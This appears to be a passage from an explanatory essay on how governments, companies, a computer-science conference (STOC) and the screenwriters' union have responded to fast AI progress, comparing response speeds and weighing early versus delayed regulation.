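If politics can't speed up enough, another option is to slow the technology. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the companies were asked to agree on a pace that outsiders could verify, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

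In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress that same month. The White House answered with a voluntary accord. The accord included independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person oversight board, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

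In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests, and evaluators inside companies with employee-like access. It would also limit how quickly AI could help build better AI. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps develop the next one. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to lead.

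Such a wait would matter most if AI research became extremely fast. Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop each generation of AI. A wait of 75 days would cut the number of generations from 2 a year to about 1.4. If AI shortened development to 14 days, the same wait would cut the number from 26 to 4, while the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would cut it to 13. With a 75-day wait, the company couldn't complete five generations a year however fast the AI worked.

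Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company's delay does little to slow the field, because Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments and its rivals haven't stopped.

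Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate but agrees with Amodei that a national law should leave states free to go further. That freedom lets states test rules before Congress adopts them, as they did before the New Deal. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

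### How one conference rewrote its rules

Small institutions can react much faster. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers a year in 2025 and 2026. AI then made it much easier to produce a paper on an important problem without understanding the problem. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* cites increases in submissions of 50% and 66% at two related conferences, while submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

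The 99-member programme committee voted for new rules for 2027, which it calls experiments. Each author may submit at most five papers, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. An author also has to record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Papers are therefore selected partly on whether an author understands the work, because a finished paper is no longer good evidence of that. The rule may also penalise good researchers who explain themselves badly.

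The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list from STOC has 1,665, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules. If each paper needs three readers, each committee member would have about 50 papers to read, compared with 24 if there were 800 submissions, although outside reviewers share the work. The limit of five papers per author can't help much if the growth comes from new authors who submit one or two each.

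Other conferences chose differently. FOCS, the other leading conference in the field, is surveying its members until January 2027, according to the *FOCS community survey* by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio. It can also learn from what happens at STOC. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-written text for 2026. For 2027 it allows such text if authors disclose it, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* by Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026). A mistaken rule does limited harm because a conference can undo it after a year.

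### A contract for screenwriters

The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 led to one of the first major labour agreements on generative AI. Under the contract between the Writers Guild of America and the studios, AI can't receive credit as a writer, and a studio can't require writers to use it. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, and a studio must tell writers if any material it gives them is AI-generated.

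The two sides reached this agreement ten months after ChatGPT's launch, before AI could write a usable script. The contract ran for only about three years, so both sides knew when they could revise its terms. But it protected only writers with a strong union, and it couldn't guarantee that studios would commission as many scripts as before.

### How the speeds compare

| Response | Time taken | What changed in the meantime |
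|---|---|---|
| STOC's rules | Within one yearly cycle | Submissions doubled |
| Screenwriters' contract | 10 months from ChatGPT's launch | OpenAI released GPT-4 |
| California's law | 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047, its vetoed predecessor | Reasoning models and coding agents went on sale |
| New York's law | 22 months from the bill's introduction | AI learned to break into a well-protected test network |
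| EU duties for high-risk systems | 80 months from the proposal to the new start date | Chatbots gained over a billion users |

The responses took longer when more people had to agree. STOC needed a committee vote and its steering committee's approval, while the AI Act needed approval from the European Parliament and most of the EU's 27 governments. The faster responses also dealt with smaller questions. None of the rules in the table changes taxes, working hours or welfare, which are the main subjects of OpenAI's proposals. Governments have begun to regulate how companies build and use AI, but they have barely started to change who gets the income from it.

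### Acting early or waiting to learn

The technology scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma in 1980. When a technology is new, governments can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and firms depend on it, and change is expensive. Social media illustrates the risk of waiting, but acting early is also risky. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act after ChatGPT appeared.

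Rapid change may favour acting early, depending on whether a government can correct its mistakes. Suppose a new kind of AI fraud will cost $1 billion this year and $5 billion next year. A law passed now has a 50% chance of stopping all the fraud, and a law passed next year, with more evidence, has a 90% chance.

| Choice | Expected fraud prevented over two years |
|---|---|
| Act now and never revise the law | $3 billion |
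| Wait a year | $4.5 billion |
| Act now and revise the law next year | $5 billion |

If the government has only one chance, it should wait, because most of the harm is still to come and a well-designed law would prevent more of it. If it can revise the law, acting now is better unless a year of the first version costs more than $500 million. But if the first year could bring an irreversible disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, even a law with a 50% chance of working could be worth more than a better one that arrives too late.

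The loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear is another reason to act early. This reason applies more to wealth funds and taxes than to technical safety rules, because the companies that would pay may become harder to tax as they grow richer and more influential.

Governments learn little from waiting unless someone collects the evidence. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can evolve with the technology. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that an OpenAI proposal described how national law would override state law in far more detail than it described how to measure the risks. Legislators could require independent tests of models and better data on job losses now, even if they wait to decide on taxes. They could also give early laws an expiry date, as the writers and studios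 did with their contract, so that outdated rules would lapse unless renewed.
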